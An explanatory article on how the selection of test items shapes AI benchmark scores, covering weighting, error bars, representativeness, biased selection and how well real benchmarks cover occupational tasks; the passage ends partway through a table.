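# How the choice of test items shapes benchmark results: sampling, representativeness and convergence

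## Benchmarks as samples of a larger population of tasks

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Evaluators run a system on the tasks and publish its score as one number, usually the percentage of tasks it completes correctly. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 500 bugs from real software projects for an AI system to fix, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from fourteen subject areas. Laboratories use these scores to compare their models, and buyers use them to choose between products.

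Few people who read a score care about those 500 faults themselves. They want to know how the system would do on similar tasks that nobody has run. The benchmark is therefore a sample, like the respondents to an opinion poll, and using its score to predict performance on untested tasks is statistical inference, even if no one says so. A badly chosen sample can mislead however large it is, so it matters which tasks went into the test and how they were selected. Survey statistics and psychometrics (the science of mental testing) have worked on this problem for about a century, and most of the tools for it come from those two fields.

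### Items, attempts and weights

An item is one task or question in a benchmark. An attempt is one run of a system on one item. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, treats every evaluation as a table with a row for each system, a column for each item and a result in each cell. Its examples range from Terminal-Bench, with 89 system-administration tasks, to MMLU-Pro, with 12,257 questions. On tasks that take many steps, a row usually stands for a language model and its scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and recover from errors. The scaffold accounts for a good part of the result. Some cells can be empty. LiveCodeBench, for example, has grown to 1,055 programming problems, but its older models were tested on earlier versions with 713 or 880, so the averages for old and new models cover different sets of items.

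Language models produce their answers partly at random, so a system may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Each system therefore has some probability of solving each item, but a single attempt shows only a pass or a fail. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe evaluation as drawing a task from a population of tasks, then drawing an attempt from the system's possible attempts at that task. The population is the full set of tasks that the score should describe. Each task has a weight, which may reflect how often the task occurs in use.

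Their smallest example has two tasks. The first makes up 75% of the draws, and the agent solves it with probability 0.2. The second makes up the other 25%, and the agent solves it with probability 0.8. The chance of success on a random draw is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. An unweighted average of the two probabilities would give 0.50.

A plain average also has weights, all of them equal. Milletarì and Kundu analyse Thinkingbox, a benchmark of office tasks in five business settings with about 100 items in each. A model from the Qwen family passed 64.0% of its attempts in retail and 45.7% in consulting services, with the other three settings in between. Weighting the five settings equally gives about 52%, a figure with no obvious use to a retail chain. Changing the weights could move the score anywhere between 45.7% and 64.0% with no new attempts.

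Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the weighted average in its general form. (The text goes back to a lecture of 2014, and a journal article of 2016 largely supersedes it.) Let M be the set of tasks, π the system, and R(π, μ) the result of the system on a task μ. Since the result can change from one attempt to the next, the formula uses its expected value E, the average over very many attempts:

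Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every task μ in M

Here p(μ) is the weight of task μ, and the weights add up to one. The results have to be on a common scale. If one task is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate the combined result under most choices of weights.

Hernández-Orallo describes two alternatives to averaging. The worst-case score is the lowest expected result on any task in M, and the best-case score is the highest. In the two-task example they are 0.2 and 0.8. Neither depends on the weights. An advantage of the worst-case score is that successes on easy tasks cannot make up for failures on difficult ones. On a large and varied set, though, most systems have some task that they never solve, so they all score zero.

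Hernández-Orallo points out that researchers who choose the problems for testing their own method can bias the selection so much that the average they report is in effect a best-case score. Few evaluators would report such a score on purpose, since best-case scores seem useless.

*From Tasks to Tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) quotes the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1927 distinguished two ways to summarize a performance. Its "area" is the number or share of all tasks done correctly, and its "altitude" is the difficulty at which a person still reaches a given rate of success. Nearly all published benchmark scores are areas, so they depend on how many easy and how many hard tasks the benchmark includes.

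### From the task definition to the test

M and p define what good performance would mean, but they are not themselves a test. If M holds millions of tasks, or if a program can generate new ones endlessly, nobody can run them all, so an evaluator has to use some number n of items. Hernández-Orallo therefore separates the definition of the problem from the evaluation actually carried out. People tend to use "benchmark" for both, which causes much confusion.

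To build a test from a defined population of tasks, the evaluator needs a sampling frame, which is a list or source from which items can be drawn. Suppose the population is everything that programmers ask of a coding assistant, and the frame is the public record of bugs in open-source projects. Work inside a company's private code then cannot enter the test, however many items the evaluator draws.

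The sampling policy is the rule that selects items from the frame and so fixes each item's chance of selection. Hernández-Orallo starts with a naive policy that tests the system on the n tasks with the largest weights. This captures as much of the total weight as n items can, but anyone can predict the selection, and developers would soon tune their systems to those tasks. Drawing tasks at random, each with a probability equal to its weight, is more sensible. He does not think this is the best policy in general, because spreading the items over different kinds of task can get closer to Φ with the same n.

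The last decision is the estimator, the formula that turns the results into a score. It has to fit the policy. When tasks enter the test in proportion to their weights, a plain average works. When some kinds of task enter more often than their weights warrant, as can happen in stratified sampling (which draws a set number of items from each kind), the estimator has to scale down those results.

Such a procedure can be judged by the scores it would produce if all of it were repeated many times, with a fresh sample each time. The bias is the difference between the average of these scores and the value the evaluator wants to know. The standard error is the typical spread of the scores around their average. A single benchmark run yields only one of these scores. The evaluator can usually estimate the standard error from the results of that run, but cannot detect from them a bias caused by tasks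 missing from the frame.

### A running example

Suppose a company wants to know how well an AI system would handle its coding work. The work consists of 10,000 equally weighted tasks of three kinds, and the system is equally likely to succeed at every task of the same kind.

| Kind of task | Share of the 10,000 | Success chance | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
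| Moderate | 30% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All tasks | 100% | | 0.74 |

The true score, Φ in the formula above, is 74%. The worst case is 20% and the best case is 90%. No real evaluator has this table, but here it lets us compare every estimate with a known true value.

The company draws 100 of the 10,000 tasks at random, gives the system one attempt at each, and reports the plain average. Over many repetitions, these scores would average 74%, so the procedure is unbiased. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for the standard error when each item is scored pass or fail. It is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score and n is the number of independently drawn items. With s = 0.74 and n = 100, the standard error is the square root of 0.74 × 0.26/100, or about 4.4 percentage points.

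(Strictly, a sample of 100 from a list of 10,000 is a shade more precise than independent draws, because no task can turn up twice. The difference is too small to matter.)

About 95% of 100-item samples would give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, which here means between 65% and 83%. Two departments of the company could each draw and run their own 100 tasks without error and report 70% and 79% for the same system.

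Now suppose the frame omits the hard tasks, perhaps because the company lists only tasks that came with automatic tests and none of the hard ones did. The remaining 9,000 tasks are two-thirds routine and one-third moderate, and the average success chance on them is 80%, which gives an upward bias of six points. Drawing 2,500 tasks instead of 100 would bring the standard error below one point, but the bias would still be six points.

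The standard error of 4.4 points has two sources. One is the selection of tasks, since a sample of 100 may contain six hard tasks or fifteen. The other is chance in each attempt, since the model fails even a routine task one time in ten. Miller shows that the variances (squared standard errors) from the two sources add up. In the example, the success probabilities vary across tasks with a variance of 0.0504, and the pass-or-fail outcome on a given task adds 0.1420 on average, for a total of 0.1924, which again equals 0.74 × 0.26. Dividing each variance by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.2 points from the selection of tasks alone and 3.8 points from the single attempts alone.

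### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Which of the two parts belongs in the error bar depends on what the score estimates. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) build their analysis on this point in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed items of one benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. Evaluators commonly report a single percentage without saying which of the two they mean.

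The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are often nearly the same, but their uncertainty differs. Benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of items, so only the attempts add noise. For generalized accuracy, the choice of items adds noise too, because another set of similar items would have given another score. With the company's 100 tasks, the standard error is typically about 3.8 points for accuracy on those tasks and 4.4 points for accuracy on all 10,000. More attempts at the same items would shrink the first figure towards zero, but the second could never fall below 2.2. Milletarì and Kundu observe that, for agents too, someone who knew the exact chance of success on every tested task would still be uncertain about the untested ones.

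NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, describes how the team ran 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks to apply the distinction to real data: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). For both kinds of accuracy, the team compared the textbook error bar (the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of the number of items) with alternatives.

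On GPQA-Diamond, the textbook error bar was much too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from sampling the items, which doesn't apply to that measure. For generalized accuracy, it was valid but wider than necessary, and running more attempts per item narrowed it. A statistical model of the items gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. All the methods gave similar accuracy estimates.

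Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Enough attempts can establish beyond reasonable doubt that one model does better than another on these particular science questions. But its lead may come from a handful of questions that happen to suit it, and a new set of similar questions might not include any like them. In that case, the data support the claim that model A beats model B on GPQA-Diamond, but not the broader claim that model A is better at graduate-level science questions.

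### What the mixed models assume

The statistical model that gave the narrowest intervals is a generalized linear mixed model, which biostatisticians and educational testers have long used. It models the log-odds of success, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is now the chance of success on one item. Log-odds can take any value, so the model can add effects together without pushing a probability below 0 or above 1.

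*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), a paper on environmental reporting in AI research, contains a compact member of this family. Its authors had several language models answer yes-or-no questions about each of 200 papers, and they modelled the answers as

log-odds = α + β(language model) + γ(question) + r(paper)

The first three terms are fixed unknown numbers: a baseline, an effect for each language model and an effect for each question. The term r is a random effect, which means the authors assume that the effects of the 200 papers are draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a spread estimated from the data.

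In the NIST analysis, each benchmark item has a random effect that estimates its difficulty. Once the analyst has a distribution for these difficulties, they can calculate the expected score on new items from the larger population by averaging the chance of success over the whole distribution, including difficulties that no benchmark item has.

The narrower intervals depend on these extra assumptions, which averaging without a model doesn't require. The simple additive form assumes that an item that is hard for one system is hard for every system by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so it can't represent a question that is hard for one system but easy for another. The model also assumes that item difficulties follow a bell curve. The running example would violate this assumption because its 10,000 tasks have only three levels of difficulty, with log-odds of about 2.2, 0.4 and −1.4, and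 most of them are at the easy end. NIST reports the gain in precision for models that are "well specified", meaning that the assumptions roughly hold, and adds that the method offers some ways to check them.

A mixed model also gives information about individual items that an average score leaves out. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 systems than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the systems. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for people and language models, or that the labels may have been inaccurate even for people. Either way, choosing items by their labels would probably not have produced an even spread of difficulty.

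The team also split the variation in results into variation between items and variation within items, as in the running example. A group of the systems averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one on whether logical arguments are valid. The table problems differed more from each other than the logic problems did, but the results on any one of them were more consistent. Benchmark designers can therefore improve both tasks by adding items, while repeated attempts help mainly with the logic problems.

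*We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a short guide to the report, recommends mixed models when, among other conditions, the benchmark is not very large, there are a good number of systems to evaluate, and the difficulty of single items is of interest. A laboratory that tests one model on 12,000 questions would gain less from using mixed models.

### Similar to what?

Generalized accuracy refers to items "similar to those in the benchmark", so its meaning depends on what counts as similar. Miller acknowledges that the larger population from which the questions supposedly come is hypothetical, infinite and unseen. The company with its list of 10,000 tasks drew at random from a real population, but most benchmarks have neither a real population nor a random draw. For example, specialists wrote the GPQA-Diamond questions for the purpose, and there is no register of all graduate-level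 science questions from which they could have been drawn at random.

Milletarì and Kundu accordingly call independent draws from a common population a modelling assumption that benchmark construction does not guarantee. Deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly argues that a finite set of tasks can support limited generalizations if the item-generation process and sampling assumptions are defensible, but that adding subject areas does not by itself extend the conclusion to areas outside the set.

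The company with the gap in its sampling frame can get a misleading result without making any statistical error. Its 100 items are a random sample of the 9,000 tasks that have automatic tests. An analyst who follows NIST's advice exactly will estimate a generalized accuracy of about 80%, with a correct interval around it, because the items "similar to those in the benchmark" are the routine and moderate ones. The company's actual work also includes the hard tasks, and the system scores 74% on that work as a whole.

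## What it means for a sample of tasks to be representative

The company whose list omitted the hard tasks could still have called its random draw from that list a representative sample. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, treat "representative" as a "suitcase word", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a word into which people have packed several meanings.

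### Six uses of the word

In four papers from 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six ways writers use the term "representative sample". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) looks for the same uses in papers on machine-learning datasets. A set of test tasks can be representative in one of these senses but not in another.

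Researchers sometimes call a sample "representative" without offering any support for the claim. Kruskal and Mosteller wrote of an "assertive talisman", a phrase that *Representative Samples, Random Sampling* (Marradi, 2022) quotes in discussing survey research. For years, researchers assumed that good results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, would carry over to other image-recognition tasks, though nobody had shown it. Experiments by Torralba and Efros in 2011 gave reason to doubt it. Large image collections can also have poor coverage. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) cites case studies in which most of the pictures came from wealthier Western countries, and the resulting systems did badly on household items from poorer countries.

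A miniature has the same proportions as the population. If 60% of the work is routine, so are 60% of the test items. Bergman and colleagues imagine a detector of hate speech in Portuguese whose developers test it on a random sample of social media posts. Usage differs between countries. For example, "bicha" means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. The sample would be a rough miniature of Portuguese text online, so Brazilian posts would dominate it. Its coverage of other countries could be poor, with too few posts from Angola or Mozambique to show how well the detector works there.

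Coverage requires a sample to include tasks from every relevant part of the population, in any proportions. Thinkingbox covers all five of its business settings about equally, so it is a miniature of a firm's work only if the firm divides its work in the same way.

Other writers call a sample representative when it consists of typical cases. For a dataset presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, researchers chose ten common first names for each combination of race and gender and left out unisex names. The chosen names are typical of their groups but do not cover the full range, since all the rarer names are missing.

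A sample may also count as representative because nothing in the selection procedure favoured some units over others. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) reports that Pinterest, the image-sharing service, uses a daily random sample to estimate how much of its content breaks its rules. The sample is drawn by chance, but it can still fail to cover every kind of violation because a rare kind may be missing on any given day.

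Finally, some authors use the phrase as shorthand for a sampling method they then describe, which does no harm. If the company reported "100 tasks, drawn at random from those with automatic tests", readers could see that the sample might lack coverage.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard find the contrast between miniature and coverage especially relevant to AI. With 100 items, a miniature of the company's work has 60 routine, 30 moderate and 10 hard tasks, and its expected plain average is 74%. An evaluator who wants coverage might instead choose 34 routine, 33 moderate and 33 hard tasks. The expected plain average then falls to 57%, because hard tasks count for more than three times their share of the work. But the success rate on hard tasks is estimated from 33 items instead of 10, which cuts its standard error from about 13 percentage points to about 7. Weighting the three kinds of task by their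 true shares brings the expected overall estimate back to 74%.

A sample meant as a miniature of its population can match it on only a few properties at once. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a project to balance the people shown in ImageNet by demographic group. The project could balance only one attribute at a time, because some combinations of attributes had too few pictures. Ten yes-or-no properties make 1,024 combinations, so a benchmark of 100 items leaves at least 924 of them with no item.

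### Random or purposive selection

Survey statisticians argued for almost forty years about how to choose a representative sample. Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, starts with Anders Kiær, the head of Norway's statistical office, who in 1895 presented a method for surveying a whole country from part of its population. Kiær deliberately selected districts that together resembled the nation in age, occupation and other characteristics known from the census. Most of his critics objected to leaving anyone out. By 1926 sampling had become acceptable, and a commission of the International Statistical Institute approved both random selection and purposive selection, in which the statistician picks groups of units whose combined characteristics match those of the population.

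That same year the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose between them. The original forms of the 1921 census were due for destruction, and they wanted to keep about 15% for later research. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the averages of seven known characteristics, the "controls", closely matched the national averages. The averages of other characteristics often matched poorly, and even for the controls the spread of values differed from the national one.

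Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, pointed out that matching the average of a control gives the right average of another quantity only if that quantity rises or falls in a straight line with the control. He plotted the average income of the Italian districts against their birth rate, one of the controls, and the relationship was far from linear.

The same problem can arise with AI tasks. Suppose a third of a firm's tasks take a skilled person one hour, a third take five hours and a third take nine, and a system solves 90%, 80% and 10% of them respectively. Its true average is 60%. An evaluator who tests only five-hour tasks matches the average task length but reports 80%. If the success rates were instead 90%, 50% and 10%, falling linearly with task length, the same selection would give the correct average of 50%. The evaluator can't tell from five-hour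 tasks alone whether the success rate falls linearly.

Neyman's example uses nine invented districts. He made the relationship increasingly nonlinear in three steps, which raised the true average from 0 to 3. For one purposive sample, the error of Gini and Galvani's estimate grew from 0 to 2.14. The formula for stratified random sampling, applied to the same districts, was off by 0.08 at every step. Neyman added that one could easily construct another example in which the purposive estimate came closer.

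Neyman's main objection to purposive selection was that nobody can say how far off its estimates are likely to be, because checking its assumptions would take the extensive survey that sampling is supposed to replace. Good results depend on the investigator's intuition and luck. Neyman therefore defined representativeness as a property of the sampling method rather than the sample. A method is representative if it lets the statistician attach an interval, which he called a confidence interval, to every possible sample, so that the intervals miss the true value no more often than a rate fixed in advance, whatever the population is like. Random sampling meets this definition, but purposive selection does not.

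National statistical offices widely adopted random sampling after Neyman's paper. According to Kalton, the guarantee of random sampling holds in full only if the sampling frame covers the whole population, every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection, every selected unit responds, and the analysis compensates for unequal chances. Surveys of people seldom meet all these conditions, because many people do not answer and lists are incomplete. Non-random samples have become more common again, partly for this reason and partly because internet samples are fast and cheap.

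Evaluators of AI systems have one advantage over pollsters, who can't make everyone they select take part. Kawano and colleagues point out that evaluators choose which tasks to run and so can draw them at random. Random sampling is harder with records of real use, where a complaint or an automatic flag often determines which conversations a human grader sees. It also requires a list of tasks to draw from, and few benchmarks start from one. *Line Goes Up* (2025) concludes that benchmarks do not sample problem types at random.

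Purposive selection for a benchmark would need good controls. Difficulty labels seem an obvious choice, but those on GPQA-Diamond would have been poor ones.

### Random samples can be lopsided

Marradi rejects the common shorthand for Neyman's result, "a random sample is representative", and denies any logical link between randomness and representativeness. He argues that randomness is a property of the sampling procedure while representativeness is a property of its outcome, so the only way to establish that a sample is representative is to compare it with the population.

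Marradi is right if "representative" means a miniature of the full set. Suppose the company draws 100 tasks at random from the full 10,000. About one draw in 85 will contain exactly 60 routine, 30 moderate and 10 hard tasks. About one draw in eight will have five or fewer hard tasks, or fifteen or more. If the other tasks keep their usual proportions, the expected score is 77% with five hard tasks and 71% with fifteen, instead of 74%.

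Neyman's definition allows for such draws. The interval of roughly nine points on either side of the score already includes the effect of an unlucky mix. About 5% of samples will give an interval that misses the true score, and the evaluator never learns whether a particular sample is one of them. Neyman wrote that these errors must happen, but that their long-run frequency is known.

Marradi's standard is hard to apply to the quantity that matters most. The company can check whether its 100 tasks include the right share of hard ones, but not whether they include the right share that the system would solve. Marradi quotes the philosopher Abraham Kaplan on the paradox that we must know the population to judge whether a sample reflects it, but if we know the population, we don't need the sample. Marradi also stresses that a match on one property does not ensure a match on another unless the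 two are highly correlated. Random selection helps because it tends to balance every property of the tasks, including those that nobody has thought to record. An evaluator who knows the shares of the main kinds of task can fix these in advance with a stratified sample.

### Why a larger sample may be no better

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, mailed questionnaires to ten million people whose names came from telephone directories, lists of car owners and voter registers. About two million replied, and their answers indicated that Alf Landon would win the presidential election with 57% of the vote. Franklin Roosevelt won with 61%. Kalton attributes much of the error to an upper-class bias in both the mailing list and the replies.

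Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error of any sample average, random or not. Let G be the result on each task in the population (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), and let R be 1 if the task is in the sample and 0 if it is not. The sample average is the population mean of R × G divided by the mean of R. The mean of R is f, the fraction sampled. Subtracting the population mean of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Therefore

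error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being selected and the result, and σ is the standard deviation of the results. The formula is algebra and needs no assumption about how the sample arose, as long as the recorded results are correct.

Suppose one attempt at each of the company's 10,000 tasks would give 7,400 passes, so σ = √(0.74 × 0.26) ≈ 0.439. An engineer picks 1,000 tasks by hand, and the correlation between being picked and being passed is 0.05. Since f = 0.1, √((1 − f)/f) = 3, and the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.439, or about 6.6 percentage points. The company would see a score of 80.6% instead of 74%.

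In this example, a correlation of only 0.05 means that the engineer picked 10.9% of the tasks that the system passes and 7.5% of those that it fails. Someone who prefers clearly written tasks could easily do this without intending to. Yet the resulting error is as large as the typical error of a random sample of only about 44 tasks. Meng's formula for this equivalent sample size is approximately f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², which here is 0.111/0.0025.

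If the engineer keeps picking with the same preference, more tasks do not help. The correlation rises with the fraction sampled, and the error stays where it was. The usual confidence interval takes no account of the preference, so it simply gets narrower:

| Tasks picked | Expected score | Usual 95% interval around it | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.6% | 73% to 88% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 80.6% | 78% to 83% | 74% |
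| 5,000 | 80.6% | 79.5% to 81.7% | 74% |

With 100 tasks, the interval around the expected score still includes the true score, but with 1,000 it is narrow enough to exclude it. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for this problem, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

Random selection prevents this by keeping the correlation tiny. In a simple random sample from N units, ρ is typically about 1/√(N − 1) in size, or 0.01 for 10,000 tasks. The engineer's correlation was five times as large, so the error was too, at 6.6 points compared with 1.3 for 1,000 random tasks. In a population of a million tasks, a correlation of 0.05 would make the error 50 times that of a random sample of the same size. Very large populations therefore make hand-picked samples worse relative to random ones, although they hardly affect the precision of random samples.

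Meng's main case is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey of voters, the correlation between taking part and supporting Donald Trump was only about −0.005. At that correlation, an estimate based on 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) would be about as accurate as one based on 400 people chosen at random.

Kawano and colleagues ran a similar test on AI evaluation data. They used PRISM, a set of conversations with language models in which users rated every response from 1 to 100, so the team could compare estimates with the true values. They repeatedly drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. When they sampled 5% of the responses, the correlation between selection and rating had a magnitude of 0.029. The estimates remained biased as the samples grew, and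 the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Adding predicted ratings for all the responses does not remove the bias, because the prediction errors in the sample are also unrepresentative. The team recommends random sampling with known selection probabilities as the basis for evaluations of this kind.

No analysis of the selected tasks alone can reveal ρ, because R equals 1 for all of them. Meng could calculate it for the election only because the votes were eventually counted. He also argues that data quality depends on the study, since a dataset that serves one purpose well can be useless for another. In AI evaluation, G is one system's result, so each system has its own ρ. If the engineer picked tasks that an older model could solve, the scores of that model and its close relatives would be too high, while an unrelated model's score might be nearly right.

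### Can a sample represent all possible tasks?

The population considered so far has been the work of one company. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that a test set used to be enough when developers built a model for a single task and the test set represented the data the model would see in use. Today's general-purpose models can take on an extremely large variety of tasks, so one might hope to test them on a sample of all possible tasks.

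The no-free-lunch theorems, as Hernández-Orallo explains them, concern a method's average performance over all possible problems. Under certain weightings, such as giving all those tasks equal weight, no method beats any other, because each method's losses on some problems cancel its gains on their opposites.

For example, a system might see three binary digits and have to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences, and each set of three digits is followed by 0 in one and by 1 in another. If all 16 have equal weight, every prediction rule is right exactly half the time. A rule that continues obvious patterns, such as 0101, does no better than its opposite. A random sample of these sequences would fully satisfy Neyman's definition, but every system's score would approach 50% as the sample grew.

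Suppose the tasks stay the same, but half of the total weight now goes to the four regular sequences 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010, and the other half is divided equally among the remaining twelve. The rule that continues patterns is then right two-thirds of the time, and a rule that always breaks them is right one-third of the time.

Hernández-Orallo argues that the theorems hold only under strict conditions, so he rejects the conclusion some people have drawn that AI research is futile. The set of problems must be infinite and include every possible problem, and shuffling the problems must not change their probabilities. Equal weights are a special case of this. He finds these conditions implausible for real-world problems, which come from physical laws, living creatures and other orderly processes, so a problem and its exact opposite are not equally likely to arise. Under many other weightings,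 some methods are better than others, although the advantage seems to be very small for optimization problems.

### A test made of random programs

One proposal gives simple tasks more weight. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes "universal intelligence", a system's expected performance over all environments that a computer could simulate. An environment here is a program that receives the system's actions and returns observations and rewards. The measure has the same form as the weighted average Φ in the previous section:

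Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

V is the total reward that system π can expect in environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. No algorithm can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the measure into a usable test by sampling random programs to serve as environments and letting each system interact with them. Each additional bit of length halves the chance of generating a given program, so simple environments come up more often, and a plain average of the rewards weights environments roughly as the measure requires.

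They wrote the environments in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random values. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in any round of interaction or lacked the instructions for reading actions or returning results. Even this sampling frame was therefore narrower than the set of all computable environments. The first bit of each program determined whether the rewards had their sign reversed, so a system acting at random would score zero on average.

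Most of the tests used 10,000 sampled programs. Legg and Veness compared an agent that acted at random, one that repeated whichever action had the highest average reward, three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and MC-AIXI, a more advanced agent that plans ahead. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness had expected, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI first. The ranking also depended on how long the agents had to learn. In shorter runs, scores were lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly, though the other agents stayed in the same order.

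The agreement with expectations is encouraging but limited evidence. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. They also regard the choice of reference machine, the computer or language in which the programs run, as perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure. No machine is standard, and program lengths depend on which one is used. If an environment needs a program ten bits longer on one machine than on another, its weight on the first machine is about a thousand times smaller. Environments with list structure would be common in a language built around lists, like Lisp, while logical puzzles would be common in one built around logical rules, like Prolog.

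Legg and Veness tried only one language, BF. They varied the number of symbols on the program's tape, the order of observations and rewards, and the limit on computing time, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. These are small changes compared with switching to a different language. Bill Hibbard had already shown that a badly chosen machine can cause serious problems.

They also consider a much more complex machine that would resemble the real world closely enough for each challenge to come up as often as it does in reality. It would be far harder to build, and its designers would still have to decide whose reality to copy. A firm that passed only hard tasks to the AI system in the running example would see it succeed 20% of the time instead of 74%, so a good sample of that firm's work would mislead the company, and a good sample of the company's work would mislead the firm. The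 right sample also depends on its purpose. A miniature suits a company that wants to forecast its overall success rate, while a company looking for the kinds of task on which the system fails needs coverage. Nobody can check whether a benchmark is representative until its makers have said which tasks it stands for, how much each one counts and what the score is for.

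## How well real benchmarks cover the tasks they stand for

The best evidence on how benchmark makers choose items is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out all but 522. A team of 29 specialists read those, kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each one.

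Some of the answers depend on judgement. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How benchmark makers choose items

Bean and colleagues distinguish four ways of choosing items. Many benchmarks combine several of them.

| Way of choosing items | Share using it at least in part | Share using nothing else |
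|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define a space of tasks and pick items from it deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: filter a larger collection by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: take a dataset that is readily available | 27.0% | 12.3% |
| Random: define a space of tasks and draw from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The figure of 27.0% for convenience sampling may be too low. Bean and colleagues give it as the total in their recommendations, but their results list the 12.3% first and then "another 27.0%" that used convenience sampling as part of a mixture, which would make 39.3%. They also describe the 17.1% first as random sampling and elsewhere as random or stratified sampling. On either reading, more than four-fifths of the benchmarks involved no random draw, so their makers cannot claim the guarantee that Neyman wanted from a representative method.

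A convenience sample reflects the considerations that shaped the original collection. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Calculators are not allowed, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A language model's score on AIME is therefore weak evidence of how well it would solve the same kinds of problem with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

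Gaps can also pass from one benchmark to the next. Of the benchmarks, 42.6% contain items reused from existing ones, and 7.7% have another benchmark as their only source. If the older benchmark lacks some kind of question, the newer one will lack it too, unless its makers notice the gap and write questions to fill it.

Synthetic items appear in 47.5% of the benchmarks, often to make them larger. A program that generates items is also a sampling frame, so running it longer adds items but no kinds of task outside that frame. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

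Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their review, which covers peer-reviewed conference papers, misses benchmarks that companies release on their own. These include several of the best-known ones, such as SWE-bench Verified and GDPval, a test of office work that OpenAI published in 2025.

### Checking benchmarks against a list of jobs

Finding out what benchmarks leave out requires comparing them with a list of what they could have included. For paid work in the United States, the Department of Labor's O*NET database provides such a list. It divides the workforce into 923 occupations and describes each by its tasks, 18,797 in total. It lists 22 tasks for lawyers, including drafting contracts and wills, presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants.

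Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with this list. Mercor has a commercial interest in the result. It offers benchmarks, datasets and training environments to AI laboratories on its home page, *Frontier data for frontier AI*, and laboratories are more likely to buy them if existing tests have large gaps.

Mercor selected benchmarks that have a system do realistic work instead of answering questions about it, and that the best models can still improve on. It then had a language model label each item with every O*NET task it resembled. For some of its own benchmarks, Mercor compared these labels with those of human experts. A task counts as covered if at least five items carry its label.

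By this rule the 29 benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or 4.9% of the list. These belong to 208 occupations, so 23% of occupations have at least one covered task. The second percentage sounds much better than the first, but a covered occupation has only four or five covered tasks on average, while O*NET lists about twenty for a typical occupation. Coverage also differs widely between job families:

| Job family | Occupations with a covered task | Share |
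|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
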